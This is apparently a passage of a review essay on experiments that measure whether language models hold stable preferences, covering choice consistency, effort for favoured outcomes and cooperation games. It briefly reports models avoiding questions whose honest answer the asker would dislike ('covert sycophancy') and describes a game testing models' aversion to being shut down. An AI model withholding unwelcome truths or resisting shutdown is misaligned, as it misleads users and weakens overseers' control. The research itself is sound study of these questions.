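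The models also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear. Wang and colleagues call this "covert sycophancy", but the models may have avoided these questions because of some other feature the questions share. The models that labelled the questions also agreed only moderately.

A similar doubt applies to leisure. A model that picks the question it has the most typical answer ready for would choose the same questions as one that enjoys them. An observer could tell the two apart by writing questions that are on the favourite topics but call for an unusual answer.

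More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions. The correlation between capability and the frequency of cycles was −0.67, or −0.60 without the models most influenced by the order of the options. In another experiment, with professional tasks, leaving out those models weakened the correlation to −0.25, which is indistinguishable from chance in a sample of 13. Some of the apparent growth in consistency may therefore occur because more capable models are less influenced by which option comes first.

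Wang and colleagues compare their design to experiments that pay people according to their choices. The comparison is imperfect because payment works only if we already know that people want money, and a model that didn't care which task it did would have no more reason to choose carefully after learning that it had to do one. The design does ensure that the recorded choice affects what the model does next. The researchers also argue that it would matter less here than in most evaluations if a model recognised the test, because it isn't obvious what the "right" answer is. But a model might have learned from its training data that clever machines are supposed to find sorting words dull.

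Other studies attach a penalty to the preferred option. In *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), as Wang and colleagues describe it, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck had models play a game in which earning the most points led to a penalty, such as being shut down. This is a harder test than ranking outcomes, because a model with a stable aversion to shutdown should give up points to avoid it, and should give up more points to avoid something it ranks as worse. Wang and colleagues also cite a study by Yamin and colleagues (2026) that found only moderate coherence in models' revealed preferences.

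### Do preferred outcomes make a model work harder?

If a person badly wants a charity to get a donation, we expect them to put some effort into winning it. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the utilities they had fitted predict a model's effort in the same way. They told each model that it was competing to write the best essay, grant abstract, report on a technical failure or translation from Chinese. If it won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. Three other language models then compared the two pieces without knowing which outcome each was written for.

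The seven models, four tasks and four kinds of outcome gave 112 combinations, each with 75 pairs of texts, or 8,400 pairs in all. The judges called more than half of the pairs a tie. Among the rest, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). That share was no higher when the two outcomes were further apart in utility, or when the models could reason before writing an essay.

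The same judges could detect other influences on quality:

| What differed between the two prompts | Which text the percentage refers to | How often it won |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred or a dispreferred outcome | The one for the preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Whether the prompt urged the model to do its best | The one urged to do its best | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | The "world-class" one | 61.2% |
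| A harmful outcome or none | The one for the harmful outcome | 40.5% |

So the models could write better than they usually did, and the judges could tell. The last row shows that the models wrote worse when winning would lead to something their training had probably taught them to oppose, so they weren't ignoring what the sponsor would fund.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these utilities are not "desires" of the kind that motivate animals, and that alarming preferences in such tests are not necessarily a safety concern. The experiment supports the first claim, which is about effort, much better than the second. A surgeon who prefers one charity to another may not operate any better when that charity stands to benefit, but would still favour it if asked to divide a bequest. Similarly, a model that ranks some nationalities above others could act on that ranking when asked to allocate aid,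 even if the ranking never affects how well it writes. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

### From questionnaires to games

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) examines whether preferences measured in one setting predict choices in another. It compares fifteen standard tests, such as dividing money with another person or paying to reduce emissions, with three games in which a model and a scripted partner made choices that affected both of them and the environment. The study used three open-weight models of about 30 billion parameters each.

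One of the games is a public goods game. Suppose each token a player contributes returns 0.5 to that player and gives the partner 0.8. Contributing ten tokens then costs the player 5 and benefits the partner by 8. A player who gives the partner's earnings a share *a* of the total weight on money, and doesn't care about inequality or the environment, should contribute if

$$8a>5(1-a),$$

that is, if *a* is above about 0.38. In the standard tests, all three models divided the weight about equally, so *a* was near 0.5 and they should have contributed. Their choices in the games implied an *a* close to zero. The tests also showed much more concern for the environment than the games did.

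The size of a player's contribution doesn't prove whether the player is selfish or generous. If the partner copies the player's last move, a selfish player who looks ahead will contribute, because each token contributed lowers the player's payoff by 0.5 now and raises it by 0.8 in the next round. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated preferences together with five departures from perfect planning: discounting the future, looking only one step ahead, choosing inconsistently, repeating the last move and choosing at random. They also analyzed the last round of each game separately, since players have no later rounds to plan for. The models still earned more for themselves in that round than the standard tests predicted, so poor planning can't explain the whole difference.

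The joint estimate has the usual difficulty in separating goals from errors. It allows for habit and short-sightedness, but it assumes that valuing an action more highly never makes a model less likely to choose it. This rules out an agent that wants the opposite of what it chooses and always fails to get it. The estimate also starts from the expectation that the models plan fairly well. Abels and colleagues accept that their method doesn't uniquely separate preferences from decision-making.

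Even so, the estimates were useful for prediction. The researchers gave the models 23 different sets of priorities, such as caring only about the environment or wanting equal earnings, then fitted their method to choices in one game and used it to predict choices in another. The predictions were usually at least as accurate as those of a perfect planner following the same instructions as the model. This is a fairly low standard because the perfect planner ignores habits and mistakes, and the method may have succeeded partly by carrying these over to the new game. But the estimated preferences also agreed across games, often about as closely as they agreed with the instructions. They agreed less well with the standard tests about money and the environment.

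Neither the tests nor the games reveal a model's true preferences in a setting where nobody has tried them. The standard tests are trusted because they predict what people do, and Abels and colleagues give good reason not to assume that they work for models. Watching a model manage a forest is a better guide to how it will manage a shared fishery than asking how it would divide ten pounds. Even then, the wording may matter, since the researchers described each game in only one way.

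### Where is the preference?

The instructions in that experiment changed what the models pursued while their parameters stayed the same. When told to value only the environment, the three models gave it an average weight of 0.99 in a game about avoiding a collective loss and 0.42 in one about a shared resource. The estimates were quite different when models were told to value other things. If these are preferences, they belong to the parameters and the prompt together, and one set of parameters can have many of them. Andrews therefore recommends assigning a model a single role for each batch of questions and testing consistency only within that role. The answers a model gives as an economist and as a biotechnology expert needn't fit one ranking.

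Changing the weights can also produce a preference. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 (8B), an open-weight model from Meta, to choose as if it had a particular attitude to risk. They set the risk parameter β to 0.0045 in one version and 0.0001 in another. They then estimated β from each version's choices on menus not used in training, and got 0.00456 and 0.000087. Researchers can't check a method this way on people, because they can't give a person a known utility function.

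The training carried over to new menus, so the model must have learned something more general about returns and risks than a memorised answer for each menu. But the new menus used the same wording and the same range of portfolios, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would be cautious with a company's money or a patient's health.

This result also doesn't show that the model wants safe returns. A logit is the last thing a model computes before it picks a token, and it could come from comparing the two portfolios or from a rule of thumb about the numbers in the prompt. To find out which, researchers would have to change something earlier in the computation and see which choices change.

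Wang and colleagues avoid the issue by defining a preference as a stable disposition to choose, as a behaviourist would. In that sense, the models they tested clearly have preferences. Wang and colleagues go further by calling many of these preferences "emergent", meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them, and by suggesting that models have private tastes much as people do. They had no access to versions of the models from before they were trained as assistants, so they couldn't check when a dislike of tedious work first appeared. It might have come from human-written training text, which contains many complaints about tedious work.
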